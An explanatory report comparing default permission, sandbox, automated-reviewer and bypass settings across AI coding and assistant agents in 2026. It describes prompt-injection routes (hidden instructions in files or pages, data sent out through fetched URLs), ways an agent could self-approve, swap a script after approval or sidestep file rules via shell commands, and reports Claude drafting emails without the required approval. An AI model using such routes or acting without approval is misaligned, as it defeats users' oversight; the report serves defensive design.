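Google's Antigravity comes as a desktop app, a code editor and a terminal program. The terminal program defaults to `request-review`, which requires approval for terminal commands, according to Google's Chinese-language tutorial *親自體驗 Antigravity CLI*. Users can switch to `proceed-in-sandbox`, `always-proceed` or `strict`. The settings screen in the tutorial's English edition, *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, shows both the sandbox and access outside the workspace turned off.

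In the Antigravity code editor, users choose during installation how the agent should handle terminal commands, JavaScript and reviews of its work. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells readers to select "Review-driven development" but doesn't say which option is preselected. Another Google tutorial advises readers to "go with defaults for every step" when installing the editor.

Antigravity's early defaults were looser. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reported that the security company PromptArmor found the agent could run commands automatically under certain default settings. An attacker who hid instructions in a source file could then get the agent to run commands the user never wanted.

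In the desktop app, each new project inherits the user's general permissions. The user can change them for that project, including which web addresses and MCP tools the agent may use. The agent also needs the user's approval before it starts a browser session.

### Kiro's "Approve for me"

Amazon's Kiro is available as a code editor, a terminal program and a website. On the user's computer, Kiro by default lets the agent read project files and run a few harmless commands such as `git status`, and asks the user before doing nearly anything else, according to Kiro's *Permissions* (updated November 18, 2026).

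How Kiro's editor handles file edits depends on the chat's mode. In "Accept file changes", which Amazon previously called Autopilot, the agent creates, edits and deletes files without asking. In "Supervised", Kiro pauses after each turn that changes files so that the user can accept or reject the changes. Amazon doesn't document which mode new chats normally start in, but a chat in a folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted starts in Supervised. There, Kiro also asks before every shell command and MCP tool call, even if a saved rule would allow it.

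Kiro handles unclear commands more strictly than most tools. If it can't break a Bash or PowerShell command into parts that it can check against the user's rules, it generally blocks the command and tells the agent to rewrite it. This way, the user isn't asked to approve a command that Kiro couldn't interpret. The agent also can't edit Kiro's permission settings, whatever the user's rules allow.

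Kiro's "Approve for me" feature, which is off by default, adds an automated reviewer. Giri and Raina (2026) announced it on November 10 in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, explaining that constant prompts had led many users to turn approvals off. The feature requires a paid plan, and Kiro charges users for the actions it sends to the reviewer. At launch, it required version 1.4.154 of the editor or 2.36 of the terminal program and was available in two of Amazon's cloud regions.

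When a user turns it on, Kiro first applies any rule that denies an action, requires a prompt or allows it. The mode itself allows edits in the project and read-only commands. An Anthropic model reviews whatever remains, with three possible results:

- If it judges the action safe, Kiro runs it. In one example, the agent adds a line to a project's list of changes.
- If it judges the action unsafe, Kiro blocks it. In another example, the agent tries to change a Git setting in a way that would disable the project's automatic checks.
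- If it can't decide, Kiro asks the user.

Without the third result, a reviewer has to either allow or block in uncertain cases, and a mistake lets a harmful action through or stops useful work. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks in these cases and brings in the user only after repeated blocks. Copilot's Assisted permissions send the user everything the model doesn't approve, including actions it classifies as clearly dangerous. Kiro at first prompts the user only in uncertain cases. After three consecutive steps with a blocked action, it goes back to asking the user and includes the reason for the block.

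In Kiro, the user gets no prompt if the model confidently misjudges a command as safe. If the reviewer is unavailable, Kiro asks the user. File operations outside the project keep their usual prompts. Users can limit what an approved command can do by turning on Kiro's local sandbox, which blocks outgoing network access unless they open it.

Kiro Web runs the agent in a cloud sandbox and approves every action by default. Turning on "Approve for me" has the opposite effect there and adds a safeguard, because Kiro can then ask the user before running an action.

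### What the bypass modes remove

Cursor's "Run Everything" removes the most protection because it turns off both the reviewer and the sandbox, which are on by default. Copilot's "Allow all" removes prompts but keeps the sandbox for users who had turned it on. VS Code also has an Autopilot mode, which approves every tool and answers the agent's questions for the user until the agent considers the task complete.

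The user's deny rules still apply under Kiro's `trust-all-tools` and Grok Build's "always-approve". In always-approve mode, Grok Build runs even `rm` and `git push` without a prompt unless a rule forbids them. Gemini CLI's `yolo` mode uses a built-in rule that allows all tools. Built-in rules have the lowest rank, so a user's deny rule should still override it. In 2025, the code editor Windsurf had a similar Turbo mode, which ran every command except those on the user's deny list.

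Antigravity's most permissive setting doesn't cover browser permissions, which use a separate list, according to a reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Some commands can still trigger a sandbox check after the user has selected full access.

### Reviewing the result instead of each action

An agent on a remote machine can't damage the user's own computer, so the user has less reason to approve each command. Cursor's Cloud Agents each run on a dedicated machine and never ask for approval. Cognition introduced Devin in 2024 as an agent with its own remote shell, code editor and browser.

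Agents of this kind often deliver their work as a pull request. The agent copies the project to the remote machine, edits the code, runs the tests and then proposes its changes. A person reviews the changes and decides whether to merge them. That person makes one decision about the result instead of possibly hundreds about individual commands. Software teams already review each other's work this way, and a bad proposal does not affect the main version of the code if the reviewer rejects it.

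GitHub set other limits besides this review when it launched Copilot's cloud agent in May 2025. The agent could push only to branches it had created, and the person who assigned the task could not approve the resulting pull request. GitHub also restricted the agent's internet access to a list of trusted destinations. Automated builds of the agent's code did not start until a person allowed them. A build may run the new code with access to company passwords, so without this rule a pull request could cause harm before anyone had read it.

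A pull request shows only changes to the code. If a malicious library sends a password from the remote machine to an attacker, the proposed changes can still look normal, and rejecting them doesn't undo the theft. The safeguards in the cloud version of Codex reduce this risk.

The review also doesn't cover actions on outside services. A Kiro Web session can have MCP servers and an AWS role that lets it act on a company's Amazon cloud account. If the agent uses that role to delete a database, the deletion takes effect immediately and doesn't appear among the code changes. Only limits on the agent's credentials or a prompt before the action can protect against this.

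The code itself can also be harmful, and a reviewer may overlook a security flaw in a long set of changes, especially if the tests pass. Antigravity has its agent produce plans, summaries, screenshots and browser recordings to make results easier to check. These can help a person see whether a feature works, but the agent chooses what to include, and a screenshot of a working page shows little about the commands that ran.

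VS Code's Agents window can apply part of the remote design on the user's own computer by giving an agent a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files in another folder. These sessions always use "Allow all". The copy keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's current work, but unless the user has turned on the sandbox, a command can still delete files elsewhere on the computer without a prompt.

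## What do open-source agents and developer frameworks allow by default?

By default, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, runs commands on the user's own computer without an approval prompt or a sandbox. Claude Code and Codex behave similarly only if the user chooses a bypass mode.

Open-source projects have no common approach to approvals. Ou (2026) observed that every program connecting to outside tools builds its own approval logic. Cline, an open-source coding agent, lets users approve certain kinds of action in advance and also offers a "YOLO mode". An organization that runs other people's agents can impose its own policy on them, as the research platform PegasusAI Studio does.

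### What OpenClaw runs without asking

People usually give OpenClaw instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. A central program called the gateway receives the messages and runs the agent. The agent can run commands on the gateway's computer or on paired devices called nodes, such as a Mac.

By default, OpenClaw sets `security` to `full`, so a command doesn't have to match a list of approved ones, and `ask` to `off`, according to an edition of its *Exec approvals* that postdates version 2026.8.1. The sandbox is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*. If a user turns it on, commands run by default in a Docker container without access to the network or the agent's usual workspace.

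OpenClaw is stricter about who may give the agent instructions. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. On most chat channels, a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code, and OpenClaw doesn't process the message. Group chats have to be on a list, and the agent usually responds only when someone mentions it. Exceptions include a few workplace channels where OpenClaw trusts every member.

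These limits stop a stranger from instructing the agent directly. They do much less against prompt injection, because the agent also reads web pages and files for its owner. If hidden text in a page or file causes the agent to run a command, the default settings let it run without human approval.

### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's developers design it for one trusted operator per gateway. They call the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Anyone allowed to message a shared agent can use all of its permissions, so the developers advise people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways. They accept a shared agent within one company team if it runs on a dedicated machine with its own accounts.

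This explains why OpenClaw doesn't use approval prompts to protect one user from another. It is a weaker argument for having no prompts at all, because prompt injection, overreach and error can all happen even when the only user is trusted.

OpenClaw's developers advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence, but a new installation allows unrestricted commands by default. The strict configuration they offer as a starting point blocks commands completely. OpenClaw's built-in security audit warns about `security="full"`, although the developers note that the warning doesn't indicate a bug.

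### How OpenClaw's defaults changed during 2026

OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default before its approval prompts were. An earlier edition of its security guide already listed the sandbox as off and described commands as running on the host first.

In April 2026, OpenClaw 2026.4.2 made `full` and `off` the default for commands on the gateway and nodes. OpenClaw called this "YOLO mode" in its release notes and gave no reason for the change. According to OpenClaw, "allow always" had behaved like "allow once" until the fault was fixed. This probably made prompts more annoying, because users could be asked again about commands they thought they had permanently approved. The fix might have reduced the number of prompts, but it came only one release before the new default. Version 2026.4.20 then stopped OpenClaw from rejecting some commands that its no-prompt mode should have allowed.

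The developers also changed what happens when a command needs approval and OpenClaw can't reach anyone. In May, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed `full` as the default fallback, which allowed the command. By the June edition, OpenClaw refused the command if the setting was left out. The earlier default was particularly risky for cautious users, because someone who turned prompts back on but overlooked this setting could have had commands run when nobody was there to answer.

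By June, OpenClaw's developers had added an optional automated reviewer. In *Safer Than YOLO*, they wrote that skipping prompts made commands fast and suited trusted automation, but was too blunt to be the only good choice for everyday use. They said they would consider making the reviewer the default for more users if it proved useful. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* now recommends it for coding agents, although `full` is still the default for commands.

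| Command mode | Commands on the user's list | Other commands |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `allowlist` | Run | Blocked |
| `ask` | Run | A person decides |
| `auto` | Run | The reviewer allows or blocks them, or asks a person |
| `full` (default) | Run | Run |

OpenClaw 2026.8.1 added permission modes for individual sessions, ranging from `read-only` to `full`. A new session in a worktree that OpenClaw manages starts in `workspace` mode, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. The agent can read and write files only inside that copy of the project, and the reviewer judges commands that aren't on the user's list. This default is much safer, but it covers only these sessions. Existing sessions without a mode keep their previous settings, and other new sessions follow the general configuration unless the user picks a mode, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*.

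### What OpenClaw's reviewer can judge

*Safer Than YOLO* lists what the reviewer receives when `auto` mode sends a command for review: the command and its arguments, the folder, the machine it would run on, the names of environment variables and an automatic analysis of the command. The list doesn't include the user's request. With only this information, a reviewer can recognize a dangerous command but can't tell whether the user asked for it. Claude Code's reviewer does read the user's messages, so it is better able to catch actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

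At launch, the reviewer could only approve a single low-risk command or pass the decision to a person. It can now also approve medium-risk commands and block commands. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. OpenClaw asks a person after three blocks in a row on the gateway, or if the review fails.

The reviewer uses the same model as the agent unless the user chooses a different one. OpenClaw's developers suggest that people who run the agent on a small local model could use a stronger commercial model for reviews. The commercial model would then handle only the commands that need a decision, and ordinary work would stay on the user's computer.

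### How a paused command resumes

Developers can also build their own agents with frameworks such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK, but they then have to decide where in the agent loop to require approval. If their code has no check between the model's request and the tool, the tool runs immediately.

To add an approval check, a program has to display a question, hold the request, possibly for hours, and then run exactly what the person approved. OpenClaw's code for approvals on a paired device is an example. Suppose a user has chosen `ask` mode and tells the agent, through a chat app, to run `python3 report.py` on a Mac, but the command isn't on the user's list.

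1. **The agent requests the command.** OpenClaw records the exact command, its arguments, the folder and the session. It also tries to identify the script file and record its contents. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to run the command.
2. **OpenClaw saves the request and pauses.** It stores these details in an approval record and sends the question to the places where the user can answer, such as the chat app. The agent's tool call stays open in the meantime.
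3. **The user answers.** The choices can include allowing the command once, always allowing it or denying it. If the question appears on several devices, the first valid answer settles it.
4. **OpenClaw checks again.** It compares the command with the saved record and checks whether the script has changed. It also applies the current policy, in case someone has tightened it during the wait.
5. **The command runs and the agent continues.** The Mac returns the output to the agent as the result of the original tool call. After a denial, the agent learns that the command didn't run.

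With OpenClaw's default settings, none of these steps happens. The Mac runs the script as soon as the agent requests it.

Without the second check, the agent could ask to run a harmless file and then replace its contents before the user tapped "allow". The protection is still incomplete because `report.py` may load other files, and OpenClaw's developers say they don't track everything an interpreter might load.

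During a long wait for approval, the user may cancel the task and only later notice the request. OpenClaw therefore cancels the request along with the task, so a late approval can't restart the command. If nobody answers in time, OpenClaw refuses the command by default.

Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw's "allow always" covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. OpenClaw deactivated older saved approvals that weren't tied to a folder. A person can also give a scheduled job lasting permission to run one exact command, so a nightly job can work without giving the agent free use of the shell. If the person revokes that permission, the next run prompts again.

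An agent that controls the screen could approve its own request by clicking the approval button. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' control software, so OpenClaw's developers advise against combining command approvals with unrestricted screen control for a model the user doesn't trust.

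### MCP tools and their labels

Users can inspect the text of a shell command, but for an MCP tool they see only a name and some inputs. The work happens in a separate program that may run on another company's server.

Products that use MCP don't share a common way to ask permission. According to Ou, no one had formally proposed adding human approval to the MCP specification as of February 2026. The same tool can therefore trigger a prompt in Copilot but go to an automated reviewer in Cursor. Ou also reports that some users of Claude's desktop app injected their own code into it to bypass its confirmations.

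Labels on tools might reduce the number of these prompts. A developer can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and an agent product can use the label to decide whether to ask for approval, as Codex does.

A read-only label describes a tool without restricting it. A malicious developer can label a tool read-only and have it delete records or send the user's data elsewhere, and an honest one can mislabel a tool or forget to update the label after adding a function. A product that skips the approval prompt because of the label relies on the developer in cases where the user might have wanted to check. A read-only database account gives better protection because the database rejects changes regardless of the tool's label.

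Rules based on a tool's name have a similar weakness. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that denying the file-writing tool while allowing shell commands doesn't make the agent read-only, since commands can write files too. The `read-only` session mode therefore removes OpenClaw's own editing tools and blocks commands.

Saved approvals for MCP tools can be broad as well. When Codex runs inside OpenClaw, "allow always" can cover one tool on one server with any inputs. A user who chooses it for a tool called `publish_page` to approve one harmless page may also approve every page the agent later publishes with that tool. The equivalent approval for a shell command would cover only the exact command.

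### When one agent runs another

OpenClaw can also use Claude Code or Codex to do the work, but users may not get the defaults they know from those products.

In June 2026, OpenClaw started Claude Code in bypass mode whenever OpenClaw's own policy was to run commands without prompts. Newer versions start Claude Code in what OpenClaw calls its default permission mode and apply OpenClaw's policy to Claude Code's requests. If that policy is still `full`, the user gets no ordinary prompts for commands.

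In Claude Code's configuration, the value `default` selects Manual mode, which asks for approval first, even though most sessions now start in auto mode. Anthropic kept the old name for programs that connect to Claude Code. A developer who uses this setting still has to decide who answers the approval requests, and OpenClaw can answer them for the user under its no-prompt policy.

When OpenClaw uses Codex as its agent, the `auto` setting normally selects Codex's own sandbox and Auto-review. It also overrides riskier Codex settings, such as full disk access without approvals. OpenClaw's `deny` and `allowlist` settings both stop Codex from running anything locally, but under `allowlist`, OpenClaw's own agent can still run the listed commands.

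### PegasusAI Studio's common policy

PegasusAI Studio is a website where scientists use AI agents to write and run large computations on shared computers. It offers five coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Antigravity and the open-source OpenCode and Crush (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). By default, these agents require approval for different actions. Studio uses each agent's own permission controls to apply one policy to all of them.

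| Action | Studio's default |
|---|---|
| Read logs, files or documentation | Runs |
| Edit files in the user's workflow and data folders | Runs |
| Write elsewhere in the user's home folder | The user decides |
| Submit a workflow to the shared computers | The user decides |

Asking about writes elsewhere in the home folder protects the agents' settings and the shell's startup files, much as Claude Code's protected paths do.

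Users can turn off confirmations for routine shell commands, but submitting a workflow still requires approval. A workflow is a series of computing jobs, and one in the paper's case studies ran 350 of them. OpenClaw's developers assume that the person who skips the prompts owns the machine at risk, but on a shared cluster a mistaken submission can use up computing time that other researchers need.

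In addition to approvals, Studio gives each user a separate container and runs every agent under its user's account, so an agent can't use resources that its user can't. The cluster's records show whose agent submitted each job. These measures limit the harm an agent can do to other users, but they wouldn't stop it from deleting its own user's files.

In one case study, an agent was reconstructing images of a black hole from telescope data, and the first two runs failed because some software images were missing. The agent found the cause and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the missing software images and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. The case shows that an agent can make complicated repairs under this policy without much delay. Thareja and colleagues don't report how often users refused a request or whether any approval prevented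 harm.

Studio's standard policy requires approval for riskier actions, and its developers have not yet fully exempted any type of action from that rule. Before they let an agent resubmit a repaired workflow by itself, for example, they want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. Studio therefore records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, but the developers had no such feedback to analyse when the paper appeared.

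## What do Chinese agent products allow by default?

Three coding agents from Chinese companies (Alibaba's Qwen Code and Qoder, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) ask a person by default before running a shell command that could change something. They differ in whether they also ask before editing the project or fetching web pages. In unattended runs, Kimi Code drops its approval prompts by default, while Qwen Code stays in the mode that asks for approval.

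All three are programming tools, so their defaults are a poor guide to Chinese assistants that operate a phone or send messages. Three products are also too few to show a national approach.

| Tool | Edits in the project | Shell commands | Network access | MCP tools | What the bypass mode removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code (version 0.17.0) | Ask | Ask | Commands that use it ask | Ask, unless the user has marked the server as trusted | Prompts |
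| Kimi Code (November 2026) | Ask | Read-only commands run; others ask | Web searches and page fetches run; commands that use it ask | Ask | Prompts, including those for dangerous commands; deny rules stay |
| Qoder app (undated documentation) | Run | Ask | Ask | Not specified | Prompts |
| Qoder's terminal program (undated documentation) | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Prompts |

### What Qwen Code shares with Gemini CLI

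Alibaba built Qwen Code from the open-source code of Google's Gemini CLI, and the two programs still have the same basic default. In version 0.17.0, a new session requires approval before it changes a file or runs a shell command, according to Qwen Code's *Approval Mode*. Alibaba has since released newer versions, so some details may have changed. Version 0.23.2 also shows permission requests as interactive cards in DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat app, according to Qwen Code's *Release v0.23.2*.

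Qwen Code's sandbox is optional, as in Gemini CLI. On a Mac, its default sandbox profile limits where commands can write but allows most other operations, including reading login keys and using the network.

Gemini CLI and Qwen Code now settle conflicts between rules differently. Gemini CLI ranks rules by who wrote them, while Qwen Code, like Claude Code, ranks them by type, so deny rules always override ask rules, which always override allow rules.

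Qwen Code also applies its file and web rules to shell commands that do the same thing. If a user forbids the file-reading tool from opening `.env`, the agent can't get around the rule by running `cat .env`. This only works for commands that Qwen Code recognizes, such as `cat`, `cp` and `curl`. The agent could still display the file with `git`, and a script that opens the file itself would probably get past the rule.

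Alibaba has loosened Qwen Code's check on shell commands that contain other commands, such as `$(git rev-parse HEAD)`, which inserts the ID of the latest commit. An agent could use this syntax to hide a deletion inside a harmless-looking command, so Qwen Code used to refuse all such commands, even in its bypass mode, YOLO. The rule also blocked legitimate work, and since version 0.16.2 Qwen Code instead warns the user and asks for approval. In YOLO mode, it now runs the command and only records it in a debug log.

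### Qwen Code's optional reviewer

Qwen Code added an automated reviewer in version 0.16.0, but users have to switch to Auto mode to get it. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* explains that edits inside the project and built-in read-only tools skip the reviewer. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, network calls and edits elsewhere on the computer.

By default, the reviewer allows builds, tests and package installs in the current folder. It blocks commands that download code and run it immediately, attempts to send out passwords, and changes that would make a program start again later. It also blocks force-pushes to the `main` or `master` branch. Claude Code's reviewer blocks force-pushes to any branch, which better protects a colleague's unfinished work on a separate branch.

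Much of Qwen Code's Auto mode resembles Claude Code's auto mode. Both products suspend very broad allow rules and bring in a person after three blocks in a row. If Qwen Code can't reach the reviewer, it blocks the action, and after two such failures it asks the user about the next action. Alibaba recommends Auto mode for scheduled runs, where there may be nobody to answer.

Users can give the reviewer hints in ordinary language, such as to block any call to a certain internal website. As in Cursor, these hints are weaker than deny rules, which Qwen Code applies before the request reaches the reviewer.

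Alibaba has also relabeled Qwen Code's standard mode from "Default" to "Ask permissions", partly to match Claude Code's name for the equivalent mode. The value in settings files is still `default`.

### Kimi Code fetches web pages without asking

Kimi Code starts in "Always Ask" mode. According to Kimi Code's *Interaction and input*, the agent can read without approval, but it has to ask before it edits a file or runs most commands. Users can approve a single action, or all actions of the same kind for the rest of the session.

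Kimi Code also used to ask about shell commands that only read. Since version 2.8.0, released on November 25, 2026, it has run them without a prompt if it can prove from the text that they change nothing, according to Kimi Code's *What's New* (2026). The command's name isn't enough to prove this, because `find`, for example, normally searches for files but deletes them with the option `-delete`. Users who want to keep the prompts can add an ask rule.

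Kimi Code's *Built-in Tools* lists web search and page fetching as actions that need no approval by default. Copilot and Kiro both ask before fetching a page.

Fetching a web page can also send data out, because the agent chooses the address and can put information into it. Suppose a page contains hidden instructions to open a file of customer data and then visit an attacker's site with the data in the address. If the agent follows them, Kimi Code can run both steps without asking the user for approval. Kimi Code has extra protection for files such as `.env` and SSH keys, but it can't recognize every confidential document. To prevent unapproved fetches, a user can add an ask rule for them or turn the tool off.

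Kimi Code is stricter about actions with delayed effects. The agent needs approval to schedule a task, and a repeating task normally deletes itself after about a week. The agent can start a subagent without approval, but can launch a large group, up to 128, only if the user has turned on a separate "swarm" mode.

One safeguard in Kimi Code doesn't involve approval. The agent can edit an existing file only if it has read that file in the same session, and Kimi Code rejects the edit if somebody has changed the file since then. This stops the agent from overwriting a person's recent work based on an older version.

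Moonshot AI's *Model Context Protocol* describes an approval prompt for every MCP tool call that no rule covers. A saved rule can name the tool but can't limit its inputs, so it can be as broad as the saved approvals for Codex's MCP tools in OpenClaw.

### What "yolo" and "auto" mean in Kimi Code

On September 2, 2026, Moonshot renamed Kimi Code's three permission modes, but the old names remain in the settings file and in some commands.

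| Mode | Name in the settings file | Routine edits and commands | Dangerous commands such as `rm -rf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ask (default) | `manual` | Ask, except for commands that only read | Ask |
| Ask When Needed | `yolo` | Run | Ask |
| Never Ask | `auto` | Run | Run |

The old names can easily mislead people who have used other agents. In most products, "yolo" turns off all approval prompts, but in Kimi Code it leaves some in place. "Auto" usually means a second model reviews the agent's actions, as in Claude Code and Qwen Code. But in Kimi Code, `--auto` selects the most permissive mode, in which the agent also stops asking the user questions and makes every decision itself. Since October, Kimi Code has let users import their sessions from Claude Code and Codex, which adds to the risk of confusion.

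When Moonshot renamed the modes, it added a guard against dangerous commands, which blocked `rm -rf`, `shutdown` and similar commands in Never Ask mode. Two days later, in version 0.41.0, Moonshot removed this block from that mode, along with a block on commands that Kimi Code couldn't analyse. Moonshot gave no reason in its release notes. The second block may have stopped a lot of harmless work, since many ordinary scripts are hard to analyse from their text, but this wouldn't explain why Moonshot also removed the first.

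In late October, Moonshot made Never Ask mode stricter about plans, which a user can request before the agent changes anything. The mode used to approve these plans automatically, but since version 2.4.0 the agent has had to wait for the user's review in every mode. This applies only if the user has turned on Plan mode, because the agent can no longer enter it by itself.

Users can also turn off the guard in the other two modes, using the `dangerous_command_guard` setting. According to Kimi Code's *Configuration files*, this removes the special prompts for sensitive files and for the folders where Git keeps its own settings, as well as those for dangerous commands. Most of these actions would still trigger an ordinary prompt in Always Ask mode, but in Ask When Needed mode only the user's own ask rules would trigger one. Kimi Code's built-in file tools still refuse to open or change secret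 files.

### Unattended runs

A developer can start Kimi Code from a script with `kimi -p`. According to Kimi Code's *kimi Command*, these runs use the `auto` policy by default and don't ask for human approval. Deny rules still apply. Kimi Code rejects the command if the developer also selects Ask When Needed on the command line.

As a result, the same request can have very different limits in a terminal and in a script. A developer might test a task interactively, see a prompt before each risky command, and then schedule the task to run every night. The scheduled task can run those commands without anyone's approval, whereas Claude Code would block them unless the developer had allowed them in advance.

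Kimi Code also turns off its usual time limits on background commands and subagents by default in unattended runs. This helps with long jobs, but it gives an agent that has misunderstood its task more time to do damage.

Qwen Code starts unattended runs in a mode that asks for approval, and the developer has to choose YOLO mode to have everything approved automatically. Alibaba recommends YOLO for automated scripts in controlled environments. Since version 0.16.2, Qwen Code has printed a warning when someone uses YOLO in an unattended run without a sandbox, but it doesn't stop the run, so the warning may go unread until the run is over.

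The same version let developers limit an unattended run by time or by number of tool calls, such as five minutes or 50 calls. Both limits were off by default. Such limits apply to good and bad actions alike, but they reduce how much an agent can do before a person looks at the result.

### What a downloaded project can change

Qwen Code gives the settings in a downloaded project priority over the user's own. It can ask whether to trust a folder, but this feature is off by default.

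Project settings can include the permission mode, and Alibaba documents a command that saves YOLO as a project's default. The settings in a downloaded project could therefore apparently start the agent in YOLO mode, even if the user had chosen to approve each action. They could also add an MCP server and mark it as trusted, which removes the prompts for that server's tools. A user can override the project's permission mode by specifying one when starting the program, and an administrator can also set one that overrides the project's.

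Kimi Code asks the user whether to trust a folder the first time it opens there. Since version 2.1.0, released on September 23, 2026, a project's settings have taken effect only after the user agrees. This matters especially for MCP servers, some of which start by running a command on the user's computer as soon as the session begins. The command runs before the agent requests a tool call, so an approval prompt for tool calls would come too late.

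Once a user trusts a project, its own allow rules can remove later prompts for ordinary actions and even for sensitive files. Many people probably decide whether to trust a project before they have looked at its files. Users can protect themselves with their own deny rules, which a project's allow rules can't override.

A malicious project may be able to run commands without going through the agent. Coding tools run Git in the background, for example to check which files have changed, and Git can run commands set in a project's configuration. Qoder (2026) fixed a security flaw of this kind in version 1.1.57 of its terminal program, released on September 19. Before the fix, a repository could run commands through Qoder's own Git checks.

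### Running Kimi Code's tools somewhere else

By default, Kimi Code runs commands directly on the user's computer. Since version 2.5.0, released on November 4, 2026, users have been able to run them in a Docker container or on another machine instead. The model requests and the user's login details for the model stay on the original computer.

Running Kimi Code's commands in a container can limit the damage from a bad command, but the agent's web tools always run on the user's own computer. Even if the container has no network access, the agent can still fetch web pages and could send information out by including it in the addresses it requests.

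The other weakness is how Kimi Code handles a configuration mistake. If it can't read the section that describes the container and has no earlier valid version, new sessions that rely on the default location start on the user's computer, with only a warning. Commands that the user expected to stay in the container could then change the user's own files. Someone who uses Never Ask mode because they rely on the container for safety would have neither the container nor approval prompts to protect them. Refusing to start would be a safer default, though it would interrupt people who use remote machines only for convenience.

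### Qoder's app and terminal program

Qoder's app and terminal program have different approval defaults. The app defaults to "Ask for approval", which means Qoder asks before it runs a command, edits a file outside the project or uses the network, according to Qoder's *Access Permissions*. Edits inside the project aren't on this list, so they appear to run without a prompt. In the terminal program's `default` mode, Qoder asks before every action, so someone who moves from it to the app may expect a prompt before each edit and not get one.

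Users of the Qoder app can choose a different mode for each task. In "Auto approve" mode, Qoder prompts the user for approval only when it detects a possible risk. In "Full access" mode, it doesn't prompt them again. Alibaba recommends "Auto approve" for routine work in a trusted project.

The modes in Qoder's terminal program closely match Claude Code's, and it accepts several of the same names, including `acceptEdits`, `dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions`. Alibaba also briefly describes an `auto` mode, in which the agent decides what to authorize. Release notes from September 2026 mention a separate component for automatic approval. Alibaba doesn't explain in either place what information this component receives or which actions it blocks, so users can't judge how it compares with the reviewers in Claude Code or Qwen Code.

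Organizations can turn off the terminal program's bypass mode for all their users. This disables its command-line options and its keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+Y, which would otherwise let a user remove the approval prompts in the middle of a task.

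## When do assistants for email, shopping and browsing ask first?

By default, OpenAI's ChatGPT asks the user before it opens a new website in its cloud browser, and again before it confirms a booking or makes a payment there. Anthropic's Claude asks less often. Since late October 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default in most Claude apps, so an automated reviewer judges most actions, which can include sending email. Claude's browser extension isn't allowed to make purchases.

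Assistants for email, shopping and browsing act mostly on accounts at other companies. A sandbox can protect the user's files from a bad command, and version control can restore deleted code, but neither can recall an email or cancel a hotel booking. Checks made before the assistant acts therefore matter more.

### A test of five agents in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They used new accounts and, where the product allowed it, gave the agent access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then asked each agent to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew permission and checked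 whether the agent had lost access.

Every agent except ChatGPT's agent mode relied at least partly on frequent prompts to the user. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. Chat mode also refused a user's request to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection.

In agent mode, ChatGPT controlled a remote browser, and users couldn't set any permissions for it. ChatGPT opened Gmail there without the permission it needed in chat mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations before high-impact actions and certain sites where the user had to watch. These safeguards are consistent with the lack of user permissions, since OpenAI could decide when the agent should ask without letting users set their own rules.

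The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval, and Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on July 2. A draft does little harm by itself, but users could only be sure that Claude would never use a tool without asking if they blocked the tool.

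Once a user had let Cowork read or delete files in a folder, it kept that permission for the session. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old session restored it. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

They also reviewed 21 research systems and open-source projects that let users influence an agent's permissions, and sorted them by how they handle three steps:

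- **Specification** is how the user states a rule. Some systems offer a fixed menu such as "always", "once" or "never". Others accept ordinary language, security labels, structured rules or program code, and some take no explicit rule from the user.
- **Derivation** is how the system turns this into its internal policy. It can use the rule exactly as written, translate it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate it, or have a model guess the policy from the user's request.
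- **Enforcement** is how the system catches violations. It can use ordinary code, ask the user, let a model judge, have a model write the checking code, or leave the check to the outside tool. One system simply relied on the agent to comply.

None of the 21 combined low effort for the user with formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products allowed this. According to Michael and Roesner, the commercial products' main weakness was that users often had to choose between constant prompts and a model reviewer they could barely control. Codex, for example, let users turn its reviewer on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once.

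All five products are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner could see the settings, the results and some of Claude's tool calls, but not the code that made the decisions. They have good evidence that Claude created drafts without asking, but their explanation, that a model had approved the drafts, is less certain. Claude's own explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request, but a model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable, and a fixed exception for drafts could have produced the same log entry. The test also covered only a few tasks, and these products have changed a lot since.

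### What ChatGPT asks about now

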